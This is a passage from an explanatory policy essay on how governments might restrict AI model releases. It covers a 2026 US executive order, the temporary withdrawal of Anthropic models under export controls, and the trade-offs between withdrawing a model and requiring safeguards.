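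The four positions conflict less in practice than their titles suggest. A government could require structured access for the few abilities that meet Anderljung and Hazell's conditions, treat the resulting delay as Toner's buffer, and use it to build the defences Kapoor and Narayanan want. The main disagreement is about where to direct money and attention, and how much legitimate research to give up for a few months' delay.

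### The US government and model releases in 2026

Until this year, American companies largely decided for themselves which models to release. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a licence.

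On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, calls the result licensing in practice.

These events show that a government can cut off access to a commercial model within days if the developer runs the model on its own computers and is subject to the government's laws. An order would have worked far less well on an open-weight model, because it wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. American officials also can't give orders to a developer in another country.

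Withdrawing a model also takes it away from hospitals and software defenders, whereas a filter or a system of exemptions can to some extent distinguish them from possible attackers. A 19-day interruption achieves little by itself. In the invented example, where restricting the stronger AI prevented 0.018 expected attacks a year, 19 days would prevent about 0.001. The interruption could be worth much more if officials used it to find a serious flaw and the company then fixed it.

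The government's decision to stop a model's release is hard to reconcile with the gaps it has left elsewhere. Gounder points out, for example, that Anthropic was acting voluntarily when it blocked the five worrying cases in biology. Requiring every developer of a sufficiently capable model to maintain tested safeguards would disrupt ordinary users less than suddenly withdrawing the model, and the requirement would still apply after release.

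Bengio and colleagues describe the general difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Governments can ease this dilemma by publishing what each intervention was meant to prevent and what the tests found, to inform later decisions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration was declining to do so in early November 2026. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the June withdrawal made anyone safer.
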